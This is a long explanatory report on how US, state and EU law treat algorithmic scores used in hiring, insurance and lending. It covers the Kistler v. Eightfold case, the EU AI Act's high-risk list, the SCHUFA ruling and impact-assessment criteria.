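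Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years of experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product jobs at PayPal, through web pages with Eightfold's name in the address. She got no interview. She says nobody told her about a report or gave her a chance to correct one. She hasn't seen a score, but her lawyers infer from Eightfold's usual practice that it scored her.

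*Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint* describes how the software works, mostly from Eightfold's own publications. A language model compares the applicant's history with the job description to find similar work under different titles. The software measures how far her skills match the job's requirements and how closely she resembles the hiring manager and the company's best performers. It also estimates her likely next job title and whether she would join such a company. A final model combines these measures into a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps.

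Eightfold says it ranks candidates by "likelihood of success". But it trained the model on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs, and the outcomes it advertises are interviews, offers and hires. If the model was trained to predict those outcomes, a high score may mean only that employers have tended to choose similar people.

The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold takes data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and also collects location data and records of people's online activity. Eightfold says its platform uses only data that candidates chose to share or that its customers provided.

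The case moved to federal court, and in April 2026 Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss it. The company argued that the FCRA does not apply to its software because employers build it into their own systems for internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on 4 August. She had not ruled by about the start of September, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still treated the question as open on 1 October.

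### Is a match score a consumer report?

A prediction of how well someone will do at work is plausibly about their personal characteristics, and employers plainly use it for hiring. It is harder to say whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency or a toolmaker.

The plaintiffs can point out that Eightfold makes the judgement in the score. An employer could list applicants' past jobs by itself, but it pays Eightfold to judge who is the better match. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) argues that the case for calling a tool's output a consumer report gets stronger as the tool moves from organising facts to inferring a candidate's qualities. It also matters little that software makes the inference. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) notes that courts have long applied the Act to reports containing opinions and gossip about a person's reputation.

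The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that enforces the FCRA, supported this reading in a 2024 circular. The agency said a developer could count as assembling or evaluating information if its scores drew on public data or on data from other employers. It rescinded the circular in May 2025, according to FindLaw. The plaintiffs no longer have official support, but the Act's wording has not changed.

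Polenberg (2026), a trial lawyer, gives the best statement of the opposite view in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*. He argues that a company that sells database software doesn't become a reporting agency when its customers store personal data in it. He says courts should ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled what went into the system and how people interpreted the results. On this view, an employer that collects the CVs, runs the tool and reads the output has written its own report.

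Polenberg also argues that the software produces a score only when someone activates it, so the developer never chooses whom to assess. That argument is too broad, because it would also cover a credit bureau, which waits for a lender to ask. His question about who gathered the information is more useful. The score would look more like PayPal's own calculation if the system's only facts about Kistler came from her CV and PayPal's records, and more like a background check if Eightfold added facts from elsewhere.

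An earlier case partly supports Eightfold. LinkedIn's "Reference Searches" showed recruiters people who had worked at the same company as a candidate, and several users claimed that the results were consumer reports. A federal judge dismissed the claim but let the users file an amended complaint (*Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*, 2015). One reason for the dismissal was that LinkedIn was carrying out its members' wish to share their work histories. Eightfold can make the same argument about a CV. But LinkedIn only led recruiters to people who might know something about the candidate, and Mintz (2015) attributed LinkedIn's protection to this extra step. A Match Score has no such step because it is itself the assessment.

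Eightfold might also rely on the exemption for a company's own "transactions or experiences" with a person, which the National Law Review lists as a possible defence. The exemption fits a former employer's reference well, but it is a poor fit for a prediction based on millions of other people's careers.

The plaintiffs' reading seems better on the facts they allege, because Eightfold would have supplied both the outside data and the judgement. If Eightfold can show that it used no outside facts about applicants, the case becomes close. Its model would still have learned from other employers' decisions, but learning from past cases is different from reporting new facts about Kistler.

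If the plaintiffs won, an employer that wanted to reject 450 of 500 applicants because of their scores would first have to send each of the 450 a copy of the report and wait. An applicant could then correct a wrong date or point out that the software had used a stranger's profile. She would find it harder to dispute the prediction itself, because she would have no record in that job to compare with a score of, say, 2.5 out of 5.

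The Act provides damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so one violation for each of 100,000 applicants would cost $10 million to $100 million. However, the Supreme Court also held in *Safeco* that a company does not act wilfully if it follows a mistaken but reasonable reading of the Act. Eightfold could therefore owe little for past violations even if it loses the argument about its scores.

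### The abandoned data-broker rule

In December 2024 the CFPB proposed a rule that would have made the FCRA's coverage depend less on the buyer's purpose. Under the proposal, a company that sold data on people's credit history, credit score, debt payments or income would generally be a consumer reporting agency, whatever the buyer wanted the data for. For other data, purpose would still matter, but a seller would have to consider how it should expect a buyer to use the data, as well as how it intended the data to be used.

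Under the proposal, the Act would have covered the household-income column that brokers add to customer files, even when the buyer was a biscuit company. It would have covered the "Diabetes Interest" column beside it only if someone used that column for a decision such as setting a premium, or if the seller should have expected someone to do so. The proposal would therefore have protected financial data regardless of its use, while leaving health inferences to the older test of actual or expected use. This distinction is hard to justify by the harm each kind of data can do, though it follows from the Act's origins in credit reporting.

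The CFPB withdrew the proposal in May 2025, saying such a rule was not necessary or appropriate at the time. Sellers must therefore rely again on the text of the Act and the court decisions on it, and *Kistler* may do more than any regulator to settle how that text applies to modern scores.

### California and Colorado look at the decision

Two states have rules that apply based on the decision a score affects, wherever the data came from. A company can't avoid them by showing that it isn't a consumer reporting agency.

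California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decisions in 2025. The rules apply to businesses that use automated tools for a *significant decision*, meaning one that provides or denies someone financial services, housing, education, work or health care. These businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules expressly exclude advertising, and they don't list insurance, although an earlier draft did. Californians have other protections in both areas, since they can opt out of the sale of their data and the state controls motor insurance rates.

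The California rules apply only if the tool replaces human decision-making or comes close to it. They do not apply if a recruiter understands the score, considers other information and has the power to change the result. When the rules do apply, the employer must give notice in advance, explain on request how it used the tool and let people opt out, with some exceptions. For example, an employer can refuse an opt-out if it uses the tool only to judge whether people can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

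Colorado's test is broader. *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on the same day, applies when an automated tool *materially influences* a *consequential decision*. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people. The decision must concern education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. This law, too, excludes advertising and marketing.

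Suppose a recruiter receives 500 ranked applications and carefully reads the top 50. Under Colorado law, the ranking has influenced the outcome for all 500. Under California law, the employer could argue that a person decided about the 50, but would struggle to argue this about the other 450. Colorado's approach seems safer, given how little the doctors in the hospital study did to correct their score's bias.

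| Use of a score | FCRA | California's rules | Colorado's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a coupon | Usually no | No | No |
| Choosing who sees a job advertisement | Usually no | No | No |
| Setting a motor premium | Yes, if the score is a consumer report | No | Yes, with possible exemptions |
| Ranking job applicants | In dispute in *Kistler* | Yes, unless a person really decides | Yes, if the ranking affects the outcome |

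All three are weakest on job advertisements, because a woman who never sees a driving job advertised can't be on anyone's ranking. Both states treat the choice of who sees the job as advertising, although discrimination law may still apply.

The Colorado law requires a buyer to tell people that it uses such a tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the buyer has 30 days to explain the tool's role and how to find out more, including the sources of the data. The person can then correct wrong facts and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

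These rights would be of limited use to the woman in the diabetes segment. If an insurer raised her premium because of the label, she could learn that shopping data was involved. But she did buy the sugar-free biscuits, so there would be no error in her purchase record to correct, and the law does not require anyone to correct a prediction or a score. Her best hope would be to persuade a reviewer that the biscuits were for her father. Even that depends on the size of the increase, because a higher price counts as an adverse outcome only if it is likely to limit her access to cover or change it fundamentally, which an extra $20 a year probably wouldn't do.

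A seller must describe the tool's intended uses, known limits and training data, but only for uses it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool for. A broker that offered "Diabetes Interest" only for coupons would not have to give an insurer this information, though the insurer would still have its own duties as the buyer. The law exempts some organisations that already comply with other legal obligations (BillTrack50, 2026). This may matter to insurers because Colorado has a separate rule on their use of outside data.

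Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. People can still sue under existing discrimination law. The state published draft rules in August 2026 on details such as what an explanation must contain, and the attorney general has until 1 January to adopt final ones.

Other places have focused on employment. Illinois requires employers to tell applicants and workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and firing. From October 2027, Connecticut will require a similar notice when an AI tool used in such decisions interacts directly with applicants or employees. New York City has required annual bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023, but a state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement ineffective. The city has since begun to investigate on its own initiative and impose fines, according to Mills.

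### Federal pressure on the states

Colorado's law is weaker than the one it replaced. The state's 2024 AI law would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and to assess the risks of their tools. It never took effect. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing among other things that a duty to avoid different outcomes for different groups would force AI developers to express the state's views. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The court suspended enforcement, and in May the governor signed the replacement.

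The new law mostly requires companies to give notice and explanations. An employer could comply with it and still use a score that selects women at half the rate of men, though the employer might then lose a discrimination case. The lawsuit may continue, because xAI can ask for an injunction against the new law within 28 days of the final rules.

The federal government has also turned against disparate-impact claims, which challenge that kind of gap. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give such cases low priority. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, arguing that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on disparate impact conflict with Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. On 17 September, Mills reports, 14 state attorneys general replied that the doctrine remains lawful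 and that they will enforce it under their own statutes.

The states have the stronger argument on whether such claims exist, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. An order or memo can stop federal agencies from bringing cases, but it can't repeal the statute or stop applicants from suing. The change may also matter less for hiring scores than it appears. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the order, the commission had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI. It had only filed a brief supporting Derek Mobley. But private plaintiffs lack an agency's power to investigate before suing.

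Some states agree with the federal view. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 bans employers from using AI with the intent to discriminate, but a worse outcome for one group does not by itself violate it. The same score, with the same gap between groups, could therefore lead to a successful claim under California's discrimination law but not under the Texas AI law.

Another executive order in December 2025 called for challenges to state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. The Justice Department set up a task force in January to bring these challenges, but it had not started any lawsuits of its own by about September, according to Epstein Becker Green. The administration has also asked Congress to override such laws.

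The most detailed proposal in Congress, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, would leave much of the state system in place. For three years it would bar states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but they could still regulate how people use AI in fields such as employment. Colorado could therefore still require an employer to explain a rejection. It might not be able to make the seller describe the data behind the score, because a court might call that a rule about development.

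## Which uses of a score does EU law treat as high-risk?

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has a single list of high-risk uses in Annex III. The United States has no such list. According to the European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, and treats uses such as sorting CVs and scoring loan applicants as high-risk.

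A company can still sell a high-risk score, but it must manage the risks, test the score's accuracy, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The buyer's duties include following the instructions and supervising the score's use. The Act calls the seller the provider and the buyer the deployer.

Annex III describes each use in a few lines, so how it applies depends a lot on interpretation. The most detailed guide is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The Commission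 does not appear to have published a final version by early December, so the details could still change.

### How a seller classifies its score

The Act applies only to AI systems, meaning machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Software that only follows rules a person wrote is generally outside the definition. A "Diabetes Interest" segment is probably covered if a model built it, but probably not if an analyst defined it with a simple rule. The woman who shops for her diabetic father could be in the segment either way, and an insurer could raise her premium by the same amount because of it.

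If the product is an AI system, the seller compares its *intended purpose* with Annex III. The intended purpose is the use the seller describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Annex III lists only certain uses within each of eight areas, such as education and border control. The most important uses for scores are recruiting and selecting workers, judging whether a person is creditworthy, and assessing risk or setting prices in life and health insurance. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it under certain conditions.

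One listed use is enough to put a product on the EU's list, even if its other uses aren't listed. Human review makes no difference at this stage because, the Commission reasons, having someone check the output doesn't change what the system is for. A ranking tool that falls outside California's rules because a recruiter makes the actual decision would still be on the EU's list. Sellers can't avoid the list by splitting a product into parts that look harmless, because the draft treats parts that jointly influence a decision about a person as one system.

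Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some tools that have a listed use but little influence on the decision. A tool qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions.

| Exemption | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Confirming that an applicant is a registered lawyer | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished report | Proposing a substantially different conclusion |
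| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Auditing anonymised hiring records for bias | Assessing the recruiters' personal characteristics |
| Preparatory task | Sorting degrees into standard categories | Scoring how well each CV fits the job |

The Commission wants authorities to read these exemptions narrowly, and a seller can't qualify just by telling buyers to have a person check the output.

Finally, a tool loses any exemption if it performs profiling, which the Commission defines as the GDPR does. Nearly every score evaluates something about a person, so score sellers will rarely qualify for an exemption. The audit of hiring records in the table is exempt only because the records are anonymous and the tool does not evaluate individuals.

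The whole test under Annex III is:

high-risk = AI system and listed use and (profiling or no exemption).

Profiling can make a score high-risk only if the score is put to a listed use, because profiling removes an exemption that such a use might otherwise qualify for. Sending coupons is not a listed use, so profiling does not make the "Diabetes Interest" segment high-risk if that is all the segment is used for.

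### Products with many uses

Under the draft, if a seller presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A segment that a broker advertises as "consumer insight for every business need" could therefore count as intended for pricing life insurance, even if the broker doesn't mention insurance.

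The seller can't solve this with one sentence in its terms of service. If the terms prohibit insurance pricing but the sales presentation features a life insurer as a case study, the presentation counts for more under the draft. Any limit on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the seller's materials. The FTC took a similar view of Spokeo, which had marketed itself to recruiters before it added its disclaimer. But a seller that excludes hiring in all its materials, as Thomson Reuters did in the Georgia case, would probably stay outside the high-risk category in Europe too.

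The draft's rule encourages sellers to be specific, since a vague description counts against them. But it may go further than the Act allows. The Act defines intended purpose by what the seller specifies, and separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose. A seller could argue that the Commission has treated foreseeable misuse as intended use. The Commission's best answer is that a company offering a product for every purpose has specified all of them. That is reasonable if the seller advertises the product for "every business need", but less convincing if the seller merely forgot to rule out a use.

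Under the draft, a system is high-risk if its seller intends the credit score it produces to help decide who gets a loan, even if most buyers use the score for something else. However, the seller has to show compliance only for the high-risk purpose. If the score also went to motor insurers, nobody would have to test how well it works for motor insurance.

### When a buyer changes the purpose

If the seller consistently limits its segment to food advertising and a life insurer uses it to set premiums anyway, the insurer may take on the provider's duties. Under Article 25, a company takes on these duties if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one.

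The life insurer would then have to document and test a model it did not build, probably without the training data. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the original seller must give the insurer information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. A seller that makes this exclusion clear keeps its product out of the high-risk category and doesn't have to hand over its documentation. An insurer that can't get the documentation would be wise not to use the segment.

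The EU strengthened these rules in July 2026 with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. The regulation adds breaches of the duty to cooperate to the violations that can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

Those guidelines will need to address the form in which brokers often sell segments. Article 25 covers changes to the purpose of an AI *system*, but an insurer that buys a data append gets only a column of labels. If it feeds the labels into its own machine-learning model for pricing life insurance, that model is an AI system with a listed purpose, and the insurer is its provider even without Article 25. If an employee simply adds £300 to the premium of everyone with the label, the insurer may not have an AI system at all. It could argue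 that it changed the use of some data, not the purpose of the broker's system. The draft does not address this case. The wording allows the argument, though a court might reject it because it would make the rule too easy to avoid.

Article 25 also has no effect if the new use isn't on the list. A motor insurer could take the same segment from the same food-only broker without becoming the provider of a high-risk system.

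### One segment, six buyers

The table assumes that a model built the segment and that the seller offers it for the use in each row. The draft does not mention "Diabetes Interest", so applying its reasons to that segment is an inference in every row. The last column shows where the classification needs a further inference.

| Buyer and use | High-risk? | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food advertiser choosing who gets a coupon | No | Advertising food is not a listed use | Inference from the exhaustive list; the draft excludes personalised marketing when discussing credit |
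| Life insurer setting a premium | Yes | Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing in life insurance | Stated in the draft |
| Motor insurer setting a premium | No | The list covers only life and health insurance | Stated in the draft |
| Health-claims handler checking a claim | No | Deciding whether a claim is valid is neither risk assessment nor pricing | Stated in the draft |
| Employer screening applicants | Yes | Filtering and ranking affect who can get the job | Stated in the draft |
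| Recruiter targeting a job advertisement | Yes | Targeting determines who learns of the vacancy | Stated in the draft |

The Commission interprets the life and health insurance category broadly, to include sickness and accident cover, private long-term care insurance, some personal pensions and policies that pay off a loan when the borrower dies. Risk assessment covers exclusions and limits as well as the decision to offer cover, so a life insurer that used the segment to exclude deaths from diabetes from the woman's policy would be putting it to a high-risk use, even if her premium stayed the same.

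The hiring category is broad too. It covers tools that search the web for candidates, tools that sort applicants into "high fit" and "low fit", and background checks that flag debts or unexplained gaps in employment. The draft counts any assessment of how well a candidate's profile matches the job description if it may limit their chances, even if the tool doesn't predict how well they would do the job. Workday told a US court that its software does not predict success, but that would not by itself exclude the software from this category. Software that only displays an applicant's unaltered work history may fall outside the category.

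The EU differs most from the United States on job advertisements, which the main US laws on scores usually don't cover. The Commission reasons that people can't apply for a job they never hear about. It excludes general advertising about what a company is like to work for, and advertisements placed only by a page's content, such as a nursing vacancy on a nursing website. An advertiser may also limit an audience to people who meet a genuine requirement of the job.

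The draft's example of a high-risk advertising tool is a social media system that takes an employer's criteria, analyses users' browsing and characteristics, and decides which people to prioritise. This description seems to cover the platform's own predictions as well as the employer's choices. If so, the rule would apply to the stage at which the Facebook audits found skew, even when the employer had asked for a balanced audience. The amending regulation also lets the Commission supervise AI systems embedded in very large online platforms, so the Commission, rather than a national authority, could examine Facebook's system.

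### Are the lines in the right place?

Motor insurance is the hardest exclusion to justify. The Act lists life and health insurance because a bad system can exclude people, discriminate against them and damage their health or livelihood. A driver who needs her car for work can also lose her livelihood if she can't afford compulsory insurance. Under the draft, a system that uses the segment to add £300 a year to a motor insurance premium is not high-risk, although one that uses it to add £5 to a life insurance premium is.

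The list's defenders can reply that a company needs to know its duties before it sells a product, when nobody yet knows how large each surcharge will be. A category such as "life insurance pricing" is easy to check, but a list could also include motor insurance and still be easy to apply. Motor insurers also have other supervisors, and the European insurance authority's opinion covers their use of AI. That opinion creates no new duties, however, so it is a weak substitute for including motor insurance in the list.

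The exclusion of claims handling is odder. Suppose the woman has private health insurance and claims £8,000 for an operation. The claims handler sees the "Diabetes Interest" label, concludes that she hid an illness when she took out the policy, and refuses to pay. The Commission acknowledges that claims systems can affect the benefit people get from their insurance, but still excludes them from the high-risk category. If the insurer used the same label to cancel her policy, that use would probably be high-risk, because the draft includes decisions to revoke cover.

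The draft takes a stricter approach to public benefits. If a public authority uses AI to flag possible errors or fraud in applications for sickness benefit, the system is high-risk, even though a person investigates each flagged case, because being flagged can delay or stop a payment. A private health insurer's system that flags claims in the same way is not high-risk, though its effect on claimants is similar. The difference comes mainly from the Act's wording, which lists decisions on granting and withdrawing public benefits but only risk assessment and pricing for private insurance. Guidelines can't change that wording, but the Commission could propose adding claims handling in its required annual review of the list.

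Lending has a similar gap. A system that assesses whether someone is creditworthy is high-risk, but a separate system that only sets the interest rate is not, even if it relies on the credit score. A lender that combines the two in one process has to treat the whole system as high-risk. If a faulty model leads the lender to charge 30% interest instead of 10%, the borrower pays the same extra amount under either arrangement.

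### Sellers classify their own products

The seller decides whether its product is high-risk, and authorities can check that decision afterwards. Before putting the product on the market, a seller that claims an exemption must write down its reasons, including why the product does not profile people. It must also register the product in a public EU database.

The Parliament and Council kept this registration duty in July 2026 but shortened the entry. A seller still has to name the exemption it relies on but no longer has to summarise its grounds for claiming it in the database. Authorities can ask for the full assessment, but a buyer, journalist or rejected applicant who looks up the product will see the exemption without the seller's reasons.

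A seller that decides its product has no listed use doesn't have to register it. This is less visible than claiming an exemption, and more tempting for score sellers because profiling rules out the exemptions for nearly all scores. For example, a seller could describe a tool that ranks applicants as "workforce analytics" and leave recruitment out of its brochure. That classification would not be valid if customers were plainly meant to use the tool for hiring, but it would go uncorrected unless someone noticed.

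An authority can reclassify the product, order the seller to comply and fine it if it misclassified the product to avoid the rules. Whether this deters sellers depends on the chance of getting caught. If compliance costs €300,000 and the likely fine is €2 million, a seller that cares only about money will misclassify its product unless it thinks the chance of a fine is above 15%. This calculation leaves out lost customers and the cost of complying later, both of which make misclassification less attractive. But several countries have been slow to set up the authorities that would check classifications, which is one reason the EU gave for postponing the rules.

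### What the actuaries want

In July, *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) summarised several changes that the Actuarial Association of Europe had asked for. The association's main concern is that the draft could cover pricing methods that insurers have used for decades. It wants the Commission to confirm that transparent techniques, such as mortality tables and generalised linear models, are not AI systems. A generalised linear model is a formula with fixed weights. A common version multiplies a base premium by one factor for age, another for smoking and so on.

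A simple formula can harm people as much as a complicated one. If "Diabetes Interest" multiplies a premium by 1.5, a customer who would otherwise pay £600 pays £900, whether the insurer found the factor with a linear model or a neural network. If the law exempted transparent methods, an insurer could avoid the rules by changing its method while keeping the surcharge. Such an exemption might also encourage insurers to choose models they can explain, and the actuaries are right that a mortality table has little in common with a system that learns and adapts by itself.

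The association also wants the Commission to classify systems by how autonomous they are instead of by type of insurance. This would remove the strange difference between life and motor insurance, but it doesn't fit the Act, which lists life and health insurance by name. It also depends on less autonomous systems being safer, and the doctors in the hospital study did little to correct their score's bias. That result is also a reason for caution about the association's request to count an actuary's sign-off as human oversight, and an actuary may approve a model without ever seeing the woman's premium.

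The association's request for guidance on profiling is easier to support. Pricing an individual's life insurance nearly always involves evaluating their health or habits, which counts as profiling. The Commission should give an example of an insurance pricing tool that it thinks can still qualify for an exemption, or say that none can.

### The start date moved to December 2027

The amending regulation postponed the rules for uses on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Commission had proposed making the start date depend on when standards and other support were ready, but the final text set fixed dates, as the law firm A&O Shearman (2026) explained.

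The standards set out in technical detail how companies can comply. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that by then they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the changes were mostly cosmetic, so the delay only gave the EU more time. A rejected job applicant might instead complain about the delay itself, because the duties that could have helped her will now apply 16 months later.

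The delay could permanently exempt some products from the high-risk rules. The rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. A system counts as already on the market if the seller put that type and model on the market before then. If a company launches a hiring score in November 2027, an employer could first buy it in 2029 without the new safeguards, provided the design has not changed significantly. A seller would probably argue that retraining a score on newer data leaves its design unchanged. The amendment moved the cut-off from August 2026, giving sellers another 16 months to launch products under this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

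### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, also applies to scores, including those that the AI Act leaves out. Among other things, it restricts using data for new purposes and requires impact assessments for risky processing. Article 22 generally bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents.

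In the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that Article 22 can apply to a company that supplies a score, even if a bank makes the lending decision. Until then, score sellers could argue that the article did not concern them because they only supplied a number. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, had given a woman a score, and a lender then refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it explained the method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

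The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank wouldn't know how the score worked. SCHUFA would know but would have no duty to tell her.

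The Court did not say how much reliance is enough. Suppose one lender refuses 98% of applicants who score below a threshold and 5% of those above it, while another refuses 55% and 45%. The first clearly draws strongly on the score and the second probably doesn't, but many lenders will fall between them.

The AI Act classifies a score mainly by what the seller says it is for, whereas under the *SCHUFA* ruling the seller's duties depend on what the buyer does with it. A broker could therefore state that its score is only for marketing and still have made an automated decision if an insurer relied on the score to refuse someone cover.

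This could help some of the people Annex III doesn't cover. *SCHUFA* concerned a score for the probability of repaying a debt, so applying it to other scores is an inference, but the Court's concern about a gap in protection applies equally to a driving score that a motor insurer buys. If the insurer refused cover to nearly everyone with a low score, the driver would have a good argument that the score itself was the decision. It is less certain that a surcharge would qualify, because she would have to show that it affected her as significantly as a refusal. The refusal of an £8,000 health claim should easily pass that test, but a missed coupon would not.

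Employers that use rankings may also have a problem, because the ranking alone determines the outcome for applicants whose CVs the recruiter never reaches, even if the employer describes the process as human-led.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what a person can find out about such a decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk in an automated check. She asked for the logic behind the result. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about that logic.

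The Court held that the company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, because most people couldn't learn anything from it. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

For example, suppose a phone company requires a score of 60, and a person scores

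*s* = 70 − 12*d*,

where *d* is 1 if she is in the "Diabetes Interest" segment and 0 if she is not. The woman who shops for her father scores 58, and the company refuses her. A list of every variable in the model would not help her much. But if she learned that she would have scored 70 without the label, she would know that the label cost her the contract and could explain whose biscuits they were. Real models are harder to explain this way, because the effect of one fact often depends on many others, and a seller may be able to choose among several true explanations.

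Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company can't refuse to explain just by claiming the information is secret. It must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. A seller can therefore still keep some details from the person it scored, but the authority or court decides which ones.

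These rights are stronger than those under Colorado's new law, which doesn't require anyone to correct a prediction. When Article 22 applies and the decision is allowed under the exception for contracts or consent, the woman can also contest it and ask for a person to review it. But she has to know there was a score, and a motor insurer that quotes her £900 instead of £600 may give her no reason to ask about one.

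## How do assessors grade a use that no list settles?

The EU's high-risk list leaves out motor insurance, and the main US decision tests leave out advertising. Assessors still have to decide how closely to check a motor insurer that adds £300 to the premium of everyone in the "Diabetes Interest" segment. They use questionnaires and criteria that grade a use by its features, so they can assess uses that legislators did not anticipate.

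Assessors make different decisions. A company's data-protection officer advises whether the company must study the risks before it starts. An insurance examiner chooses which models to examine more closely. A government official who buys or builds a system decides which safeguards it needs. An auditor tests a system against a stated measure, such as a ratio of selection rates. An investor or rating agency mainly wants to know whether a failure would cost the company money, which a surcharge on the wrong customers may not do.

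Even the right measure depends on the use. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue for developers and auditors, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) note that software that analyses job applications needs different criteria from software that inspects car bodies.

### Nine criteria from Europe's data-protection authorities

Under the GDPR, a company must carry out a *data protection impact assessment* before using personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The company describes the use and its purpose, judges whether the use is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks and sets out how it will reduce them. If the remaining risk is high, the company must consult the data-protection authority. A company that skips a required assessment can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

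The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the national data-protection authorities before the GDPR took effect, gave nine criteria for spotting high risk in its *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017). It advised that a use that meets two of them needs a DPIA in most cases.

The table applies the criteria to three buyers of the diabetes segment. It assumes that each buyer adds the label to its own customer or applicant file and acts on it automatically, and that the employer has only a few hundred applicants.

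| Criterion | Food advertiser | Life insurer | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | No | Yes | Yes |
| Systematic monitoring | No | No | No |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large scale | Yes | Yes | No |
| Combining datasets in ways people would not expect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
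| Vulnerable people, or a clear imbalance of power | No | No | Yes |
| New technology | No | No | No |
| Can keep someone from a service or contract | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Criteria met** | **4** | **6** | **6** |

All three buyers need an assessment, including the advertiser sending coupons. Even if the advertiser mailed only a few people and argued that a shopping label is not health data, it would still meet two criteria. A shop that used only its own sales records might not need an assessment. In one of the Working Party's examples, a website selling vintage car parts shows advertisements based on what people viewed or bought there. It meets only the scoring criterion and needs no assessment.

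The criteria don't distinguish between deciding who gets a coupon and deciding who gets a job because they determine only whether a company must assess the risks. The difference should appear in the assessment, where the employer has to consider that a wrong label could keep someone from getting a job. Two careful officers could also disagree about whether an assessment is required, because meeting one criterion can be enough, while a company that meets several can still decide that the risk is not high if it documents its reasons.

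The guidelines are more useful when a buyer changes what it does with a score. The Article 29 Working Party advised that a new purpose can change the risk and so require an assessment. An insurer whose marketing department bought the segment would need to reassess the risk before its underwriters used it. But a company doesn't have to publish its assessment, so the woman who shops for her diabetic father could not check whether the insurer had done one.

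### Canada's points and levels

Canadian federal departments must complete a scored questionnaire when they automate administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The department's level depends on its score as a share of 169:

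- Level I, little or no impact: 0–25%
- Level II, moderate impact: 26–50%
- Level III, high impact: 51–75%
- Level IV, very high impact: 76–100%

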